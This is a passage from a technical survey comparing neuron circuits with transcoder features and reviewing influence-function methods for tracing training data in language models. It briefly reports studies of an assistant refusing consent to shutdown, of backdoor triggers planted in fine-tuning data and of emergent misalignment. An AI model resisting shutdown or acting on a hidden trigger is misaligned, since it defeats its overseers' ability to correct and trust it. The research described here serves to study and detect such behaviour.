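The three W's are learned matrices, SiLU is the activation function, and × multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. The last matrix, the down-projection, combines these activations into the output m, which the block adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 14,336 entries per layer and m has 4,096. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of m as the neurons, while Arora and colleagues use the entries of h.

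The difference matters because the nonlinear function acts on each entry of h separately, so each neuron switches on or off on its own. The entries of m are not separated in this way, so one could in principle rotate the output space and adjust the rest of the network to match, which would change the values in m but not the model's behavior.

Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and the down-projection writes it in the direction (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, −0.6). The output is (1.0, −0.6, 0.8, −1.2). If the gradient of the logit difference is (1, −1, 1, −1), the block contributes 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 3.6. A circuit made of activations captures the full contribution with one node, while a circuit made of output entries needs all four to capture 90% of that contribution.

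### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, with four sentence patterns.

| Prompt | Verb | Counterfactual prompt | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
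| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each pattern, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others, using mean ablation. They compared neurons with published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the Llama Scope collection, which have eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The SAE circuits could include error nodes whose scores were high enough.

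With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP, which treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constant, closed the remaining gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The neurons caught up partly because RelP improved their circuits more than it improved SAE circuits. It improved SAE circuits for MLP outputs only slightly and did not improve those for the residual stream.

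Circuits of neurons were also much smaller than the alternatives when the researchers scored nodes without counterfactual prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs, and came close to SAE circuits. But all these tests cover one grammatical rule in short, regular sentences. On more varied tasks, Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur from one example to the next.

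A small set of neurons can also have many connections. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections per example, and needed about 100,000 of those connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to study how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph contained an intermediate step, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, although a model could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

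Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind:

1. Add up the model's five highest logits and use RelP to score each neuron's contribution to the total.
2. Keep the neurons that contribute at least 0.5%, but leave out 12 that are active on every task.
3. Look up an automatically generated description of what each remaining neuron responds to, and group neurons with related descriptions.
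4. Multiply the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and see how the answer changes.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in Anthropic's graph, although the two teams studied different models.

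The match alone is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand. Some neurons also fit their group only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

The interventions are more convincing. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One "say a capital" neuron had a consistent effect across the whole dataset. In most examples, setting its activation somewhere between zero and twice the usual value made the model name the state instead of the capital.

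### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, it is unclear what transcoders add. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.

To compare the two, they made the neurons sparse by keeping only the largest activations in each layer, typically 32 to 128 per token. They also split every neuron into two features, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. The reason lies in the formula for h. If g and u are a neuron's entries in W_gate x and W_up x, its activation is close to g × u when g is large, and its gradient with respect to the input is roughly

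u × (the neuron's row of W_gate) + g × (its row of W_up)

With g = 3 and u = 3, the gradient points along the sum of the W_gate and W_up rows. With g = 3 and u = −3, it points along the W_up row minus the W_gate row. Different inputs therefore produce positive and negative activations, which push the output in opposite directions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). They found such features in all 13 open transcoders they examined. The table shows how common these features were two thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models.

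| Model | Share of all features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the features but account for most activations because they fire far more often than the rest. They are less common in early layers. In attribution graphs, they made up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers, and at least 40% in the last third for every transcoder except one.

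Transcoder features that copy neurons can also carry out the same computation as those neurons. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer, and setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that wrote to the same part of the output space, most of them closely aligned with neurons. Removing the features' contributions reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

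### Sparse neurons and transcoders compared

Whether neurons or transcoder features do better depends on the measure. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP outputs in Gemma 3 4B with the contributions of only the most active neurons, the model's predictions changed badly. They then trained a linear map to correct the output, which brought the predictions closer to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, than transcoders did. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, so part of what they reconstruct seems to matter little for the predictions. The KL comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained directly to lower KL divergence and the released transcoders apparently had no such adjustment.

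In attribution graphs for 30 prompts, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection had a higher replacement score than neurons when each used 10 to 100 active features per token. TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, did not score higher than neurons. A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that a graph describes the model's own mechanism.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the mechanism more directly by comparing Jacobians, the matrices of rates at which each output changes with each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was the same with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with the remaining features alone. The remaining features therefore help reproduce the MLP's output but capture little of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

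Neuron features are also more likely to recur when training starts from different random values. In two TopK transcoders with about 32,000 features each, roughly 9,800 features recurred, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features each, only about 22,000 recurred. In JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a threshold for each feature, about 67,000 features recurred at a width of 262,000, but only 13,000 of these were neuron features. A feature can therefore recur without copying a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these other recurring features represent.

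Neuron graphs can also guide changes to a model. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced which neurons made Gemma 3 27B produce distressed replies after users repeatedly rejected its answers. They multiplied the output weights of 41 neurons by −4. The share of conversations that a judge model rated as clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general tests stayed the same.

### Two steps rewritten as one

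CLTs have a further problem, because their features can write directly to later layers and skip the steps in between. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

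- n₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- n₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- n₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- n₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second layer combines the results:

output = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then n₁ and n₄ are 1, the other two are 0, and the output is 1. If c changes to 1, n₄ falls to 0 and so does the output.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a per-layer transcoder (PLT) on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The PLT kept the network's two steps, but the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in its first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly.

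The CLT's account implies that the second layer doesn't need the first layer's results. But in the real network, setting n₁ through n₄ to zero makes the output ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input. The account is therefore wrong about this intervention, even though it gives the right output for every possible input.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Anthropic's version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features that write one such vector each have a total length of 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N for one feature and N for separate features. The tanh function in the penalty further reduces the penalty for the extra vectors, and a TopK transcoder doesn't penalize them at all, since TopK limits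 only the number of active features.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a PLT trained under otherwise similar conditions had about the same number in every layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports a milder pattern in Qwen3-8B. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features per token, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. But the count peaked in the middle of the network, at 14.4 in layer 16.

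Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for a passage of the MIT software licence that Gemma 2 2B completes with "sell". The PLT graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these features changed the answer to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph contained no such features and suggested that the model had memorised the passage. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the CLT graph could still be right. The two transcoders came from different developers, so writing across layers isn't the only difference between them.

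In the comments on the forum version of the paper, one reader suggested that faithfulness is really about how well a replacement model does on unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that two different mechanisms can give the same outputs even on those inputs. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication both give the right answer to any multiplication problem, but intervening on the intermediate steps could still tell them apart. The reader answered that a circuit's unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

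The paper's preferred remedy is to penalise each layer's vector separately, so that the penalty for N vectors is N instead of √N. Another reader had tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

### An error within a single layer

PLTs can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note that describes its results as very preliminary, studies a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

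y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder normally learns these two parts for each input. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this point and produced all three outputs at once. The sparsity penalty favours this because one active feature replaces three, but the original network does not treat that point specially.

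Suppose the extra feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, and the feature writes this value to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated point, this gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1). If the second input falls to 0.9, the activation also falls to 0.9, and the feature writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The real network gives (1, 0.9, 1), because each output depends only on its own input.

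The Jacobian reveals this error, so Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. The memorised feature disappeared, although some other features were still slightly off. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in language models, because superposition probably adds effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should ignore.

Neurons avoid these errors because they are parts of the original network. A neuron circuit can still mislead, since it leaves out most of the neurons and the ones it keeps are chosen using estimated scores.

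### What learned features still offer

The main argument for learned features is that they are easier for people to understand. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, reports that SAE features score much better than neurons on automated interpretability tests, even when the comparison includes only the most active neurons in each layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a smaller difference with another test, in which a judge model is given ten excerpts for each of two units and must match another excerpt to one of them. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but clearly worse when the excerpts covered a wider range of activations.

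Automatic descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose attribution score almost perfectly separates additions with a sum ending in 1 from all others, but its description mentions the word "and" before lists. They also concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group neurons. Feature circuits involve a similar compromise. Shi and colleagues point out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller than the ones with high faithfulness, and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

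Transcoders can also isolate concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security" on Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% for the best transcoder and 0.6% for neurons, so the advantage varies a lot.

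In another example, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in one layer responded to the word, but each had other meanings as well:

- One responded to "red" and "transparent".
- One responded to colours in general.
- One responded to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

One transcoder had features that responded specifically to "red". The output direction of one such feature was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. A graph with this feature is easier to read than one with several ambiguous neurons. This is only one example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features.

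Developers need to train a transcoder only once per model. *Cross-Layer TopK* released its weights for Qwen3-8B, so other researchers can use them without training their own. In its setup, fixing the number of active features also made each training step 2.9 times as fast. This method avoids the repeated runs that JumpReLU needs to reach a chosen sparsity.

Neurons are more convenient when the model keeps changing, as when researchers compare circuits at different stages of training. They may also be better for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder for a model of that size. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models.

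## Influence functions at the scale of language models

Influence functions estimate which training documents led a model to give an answer, without retraining the model. Circuits and attribution graphs instead describe how the trained model arrives at that answer. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. Much of the work since then has aimed to reduce the computation they require.

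### Deriving the influence score

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over N documents. For a language model, the loss L is low when the model gives the actual text a high probability. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive the effect of removing one document d on the loss for a query q, which here means a prompt together with its answer:

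1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, because the pulls of the individual documents cancel out.
2. Removing d takes away its pull and leaves a gradient of −∇L(d)/N.
3. The parameters shift by some amount Δθ until the gradient is zero again. The Hessian H of the average loss describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The shift is therefore Δθ ≈ H⁻¹∇L(d)/N.
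4. A small shift changes the query's loss by ∇L(q) · Δθ.

The factor 1/N is the same for every document, so the usual score leaves it out:

score = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

A positive score means that removing the document should raise the loss on the query, so the document helped the model give that answer. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training documents have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). A plain dot product with the query's gradient gives both documents a score of 2. If the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the inverse Hessian divides each entry by its curvature, so the first document scores 1 × 2/4 = 0.5 and the second scores 1 × 2/1 = 2. Removing the first document has less effect because the loss on the other documents rises more steeply when the first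 parameter changes, so that parameter moves less. With 1,000 training documents, removing the first is predicted to increase the query's loss by 0.0005, and removing the second by 0.002.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely reach one, so researchers usually add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature. This keeps the inverse stable but changes the scores. With λ = 1, the two documents score 2/5 = 0.4 and 2/2 = 1, so the second is 2.5 times as influential as the first instead of four times.

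Damping also changes what the score predicts. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reports that influence functions match the results of actual retraining poorly in neural networks, but better match a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this function describes how the trained model would change if one document's weight changed while a penalty kept the model close to its current parameters and outputs. The function would miss any large reorganisation of the network that the document caused during training.

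### Why nobody computes it directly

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Just storing it at two bytes per entry would take two million terabytes. Older methods such as LiSSA avoid storing the matrix by approximating H⁻¹∇L(q) iteratively, but they may need thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes about as much computation as a gradient.

The number of training documents is the other obstacle. A trillion tokens make about two billion sequences of 512 tokens, and the gradient of each sequence has as many entries as the model has parameters. Storing all the gradients for a billion-parameter model would again take about 2 × 10¹⁸ numbers, and recomputing them for every query would mean processing the whole corpus each time.

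Four methods reduced these computing requirements in different ways. Grosse and colleagues adapted a curvature approximation called EK-FAC to language models. TRAK, by Park and colleagues, compresses gradients using random projections. LoGra, by Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), compresses them without first constructing the full gradients. TrackStar, by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), adds corrections for searching a pretraining corpus.

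| Method | Largest language model in the original paper | Data searched | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 52 billion parameters | Part of the pretraining corpus | Influential text is more abstractly related to the query in larger models |
| TRAK | 300 million | A fine-tuning dataset of facts | As accurate as methods that retrain thousands of models, and 100 to 1,000 times faster |
| LoGra | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens | Up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC |
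| TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | Better than BM25 at finding influential passages, worse at finding passages that state the fact |

TRAK's speed comparison comes from smaller models, an image classifier and BERT-base.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC simplifies the Hessian in several stages. It drops the part of the curvature that comes from the network's nonlinearity and keeps the part that comes from the loss. It then treats each layer separately, ignoring any effect that a change in one layer has on the curvature in another. Even so, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its block of the Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

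The largest saving comes from the form of a layer's gradient, which for each token is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC, which EK-FAC builds on, assumes that these two factors are statistically independent. It can then replace the block with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, and invert each separately.

K-FAC's assumption that a layer's inputs and output gradients are independent can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight and the data has two tokens. The input and the output gradient are both 2 for the first token and both 0 for the second, so the weight's gradients are 4 and 0, and their mean square is 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the mean squares of the inputs and the output gradients, which are both 2, and gets 4. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the mean squared gradient along each of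 them, which gives the correct 8 here. In a larger layer, the directions may still be wrong.

Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They judged accuracy by the local quantity described above, not by retraining. To save computation on the documents, they processed dozens of queries in one pass and used word overlap to select promising sequences. They also computed influence using only the parameters of the MLP blocks.

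One of the study's queries was a conversation in which an AI assistant does not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal is about to lose its human companions, and another top sequence described a man close to death in a desert. The influence was spread over many sequences, which suggests that the model's typical answers do not come from memorising a few documents. Reversing the order of the key phrases in a training sequence reduced its influence to almost zero.

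These findings are based largely on reading the top-ranked sequences, and nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without those sequences. The search also covered only a fraction of the corpus, so it probably missed sequences with even more influence. The assistant in the conversation was a fine-tuned model, but the influence scores are for pretrained models.

### Compressing the gradients

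TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it from billions of numbers to, typically, a few thousand. This random projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which TRAK uses to compute its scores. TRAK then treats the network as if its output depended linearly on its parameters. This turns the problem into logistic regression, where statisticians already had an accurate formula for the effect of removing an example.

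*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting scores for all training documents as

scores = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where φ(q) is the compressed gradient of the query, Φ stacks the compressed gradients of the training documents, and Q reduces the weight of documents that the model already predicts with confidence. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. With k = 4,096 it has only 16.8 million entries, however large the model is.

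Projecting to too few dimensions makes it hard to separate influential documents from unrelated ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, projection from d dimensions to k shrinks a document's influence on itself to about k/d of its original size, while the bound on the scores of unrelated documents shrinks only to about the square root of that fraction. If the projection keeps 1% of the dimensions, a document's influence on itself falls about a hundredfold, but the bound falls only about tenfold.

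The size of the random matrix is a problem in large models. Reducing the 16.8 million gradients of a single layer to 4,096 numbers requires a matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra instead compresses the layer's input from 4,096 numbers to 64, does the same to the output gradient, and then multiplies the two. The result still has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two projection matrices together have only about 520,000 entries, and LoGra never has to form the full gradient.

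### TrackStar's corrections

TrackStar also compresses gradients, but first rescales them using statistics from the optimiser, the algorithm that updated the parameters in training. Its curvature estimate combines the gradients of the training documents with those of the queries, so directions that all the queries share, such as those that reflect a common question format, count for less. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1 so that a document can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

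For example, if the query gradient is again (1, 1) and we ignore curvature, a document with the gradient (20, 0) has a dot product of 20 with the query. A document with the gradient (3, 3) has a dot product of only 6, although its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. After scaling all the gradients to length 1, the first document scores 0.71 and the second 1.

Scaling can also favour the wrong documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) applied scaling to every method they tested. When they looked for the sources of facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute these results to the scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

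Chang and colleagues measured influence with a tail-patch test, which trains the model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measures how much the answer's probability changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test in which TrackStar did much worse. A step on its top 20 passages changed the probability of a generated sentence by 10.3%, compared with 8.9% for random passages and 68.3% for BM25's. But this experiment used a small GPT-2 model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia, and it left the queries out of TrackStar's curvature estimate.

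### Current tools and what they cost to run

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free library, released in June 2026, that includes the first public implementation of TrackStar. On one machine with eight A100 chips, the library computed plain gradient dot products for models of up to 72 billion parameters and EK-FAC scores for models of up to 14 billion. It can save compressed gradients and reuse them, so later queries don't need another pass over the documents.

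Experiments with the library also show that the methods needing less compute are less accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and trained 400 more models on subsets of the data. EK-FAC reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18, while MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, reached 0.98.

Another library, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), followed in September. It reduces computation by representing each gradient either as a full matrix or as the layer's separate inputs and output gradients, both of which are exact. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a sequence of 512 tokens, the separate vectors take 4.2 million numbers and the full matrix takes 16.8 million. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the matrix is smaller. For each layer and operation, the library estimates how much arithmetic each representation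 requires and uses the one that requires less.

This table shows how many 512-token sequences each of four libraries processed per second with EK-FAC on four H200 chips. A dash means the library ran out of memory.

| Library | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 32 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 337 | 116 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | 49.9 | 25.6 | 6.9 | – |
| Kronfluence | 8.3 | 1.0 | – | – |
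| Bergson | 2.9 | 1.0 | – | – |

Much of dattri-LLM's speed advantage over Kronfluence and Bergson comes from compression. Those two ran EK-FAC with full-size matrices, while dattri-LLM and LogIX reduced both sides of each layer to 64 dimensions. LogIX is therefore the fairer comparison, and dattri-LLM was 2.3 to 6.8 times as fast as LogIX at the sizes shown.

Even the fastest library is far too slow to search a full pretraining corpus for a large model. At 5.6 sequences per second, one pass over a trillion tokens would take four H200 chips about 11 years. The same pass would take a little over two months for the smallest model in the table. These figures are rough because the test used only 512 sequences and included fixed start-up costs.

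### Matching text instead of estimating influence

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. Because it doesn't compute gradients, it can search a complete training corpus of several trillion tokens within seconds. It works only for models whose training data is open to search, such as the institute's own OLMo models.

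A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the output, since the model might have written the same words without that document. Exact matching also misses a document that taught the model the same fact in other words, which an influence function could in principle find.

### The objection that influence functions fail

Researchers disagree about whether influence functions find such documents in practice. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested them on Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They used data where certain training examples were expected to rank first. For instance, if a model gives a harmful reply after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, the harmful ones should rank first.

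The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama2-7b. DataInf and LiSSA estimate the inverse Hessian, and "gradients only" leaves it out. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on the two texts.

| Method | Harmful examples, 50% of data | Harmful examples, 8% of data | Same emotion, five classes | Same backdoor trigger, five triggers |
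|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients only | 95.0 | 0.1 | 26.7 | 42.6 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 0.3 | 27.2 | 42.6 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 7.3 | 33.2 | 26.0 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.7 | 88.5 | 100 |

A backdoor trigger is a phrase planted in the training data to make a model misbehave. When 8% of the data was harmful, all three gradient methods did worse than random choice, which would be right 8% of the time. In one case, DataInf traced instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper. Influence functions did well on arithmetic problems, but so did every other method.

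The expected answer is only an assumption about what caused the output, and representation similarity is good at finding texts of the same kind. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on only the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar exercises, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by influence functions.

They suggest three reasons for the failures. One is that the Hessian of a large model is close to zero in most directions, so its inverse after damping is nearly the same in every direction and corrects very little. This would explain why LiSSA scored almost the same as gradients alone. But flat directions are not enough to cause the problem. In the two-parameter example, damping of 0.1 gives scores of 0.49 and 1.82, and adding a million flat directions in which the documents have no gradient would change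 neither score. The correction disappears only if the damping is large compared with the curvature in the directions of the gradients. Damping of 100 gives nearly equal scores of 0.0192 and 0.0198.

Another reason is that fine-tuning may not settle at a clear minimum, which would make the gradients at the end of training unreliable. The accuracy of DataInf and of plain gradients rose and fell together during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

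Li and colleagues consider the last reason, that changes in a model's parameters need not reflect changes in its behaviour, the most fundamental. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmful examples and on harmless ones moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose to 91% after the harmful examples and stayed below 1% after the harmless ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the influence score also depends on the direction of the shift. For example, with a query gradient of (1, 1), a shift of (1, 1) raises the loss by 2, while an equally long shift of (1, −1) leaves it unchanged.

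### Better curvature estimates

Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so a better curvature estimate might have given better results. Hong and colleagues studied how the curvature estimate affects attribution in networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, training about 5,000 models per setting to measure the LDS. The exact Hessian generally did best. Scores fell as they ignored the network's own curvature, then treated the layers separately, then used EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC.

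The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 35% to 70% of the total error in the curvature estimate, but the largest errors did not always lower LDS the most. Early in training, dropping the network's own curvature, a standard simplification that EK-FAC also makes, caused only 3.5% of the error but 72% of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 passes through the data, it caused only 5% of the drop. This supports Li and colleagues' concern about models that have not converged. The networks in these experiments classified 8 × 8 pixel images of digits, so the results may not carry over to language models.

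Sindlinger and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with and once without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern or mention both parts of a fact. They kept only the queries that the model trained with those sentences got right and the other got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. To isolate the pattern, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a query than an incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

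K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and gradients without curvature correction consistently did worst, as expected from Hong and colleagues' results. The best results ranged from 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, presumably because it could match the word "himself", but it did not beat the best influence method on any other pattern.

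TrackStar was the best method for facts, with at most 35%. Of the top results K-FAC gave for the sources of facts in Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. These sentences may still be right answers, since a model may learn to guess a common name from seeing it often. The experiment shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not how much each one mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, although influence scores are sensitive to randomness in training.

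### Attributing a concept

A better Hessian still gives the influence on one particular answer, and much of what determines its exact wording may be irrelevant to the researcher's question. The gradients also depend on the choice of loss and on how the method averages over tokens, as Yu and colleagues found. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead attribute the activation of a concept inside the model. They choose a direction v in one layer, such as one that is active when the model behaves maliciously, and replace the query's gradient in the formula:

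score = ∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here a(q) is the layer's activation on the query. The rest of the calculation stays the same, including the EK-FAC estimate of the Hessian.

Concept Influence was tested on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Half of each training set was made up of such examples. The researchers ranked the data, removed the top or bottom part, trained again, and had another model rate how "evil" the answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples sometimes produced a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset.

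The choice of target affects which data an influence method picks out. In one example, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential data by sparse autoencoder features. Ordinary influence functions picked out topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence picked out historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

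Two simpler methods don't use gradients. The vector filter scores a document by v · a(d), which is how strongly the document activates the concept. Projection difference subtracts the activation on the answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose a training answer has an activation of 3.0 and the model's own answer has 2.8. The vector filter gives a score of 3.0, but projection difference gives only 0.2 because the model has little left to learn from the training answer.

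Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the training data looked very different from the behaviour it caused, as when training on school mathematics with mistakes made a model malicious.

The vector filter did best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public collection of conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When the model was fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest, it also reached 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better when more than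 10% of the data was kept.

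## Retraining as the test of data attribution

The most direct way to find out whether a training document mattered is to remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs. This needs no assumptions about curvature or whether training reached a minimum. But it takes a training run for every document tested, and the results vary randomly from run to run. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that this variation often hides the effect of removing a single example. When they tested attribution methods on single removals, every method's correlation with retraining dropped sharply.

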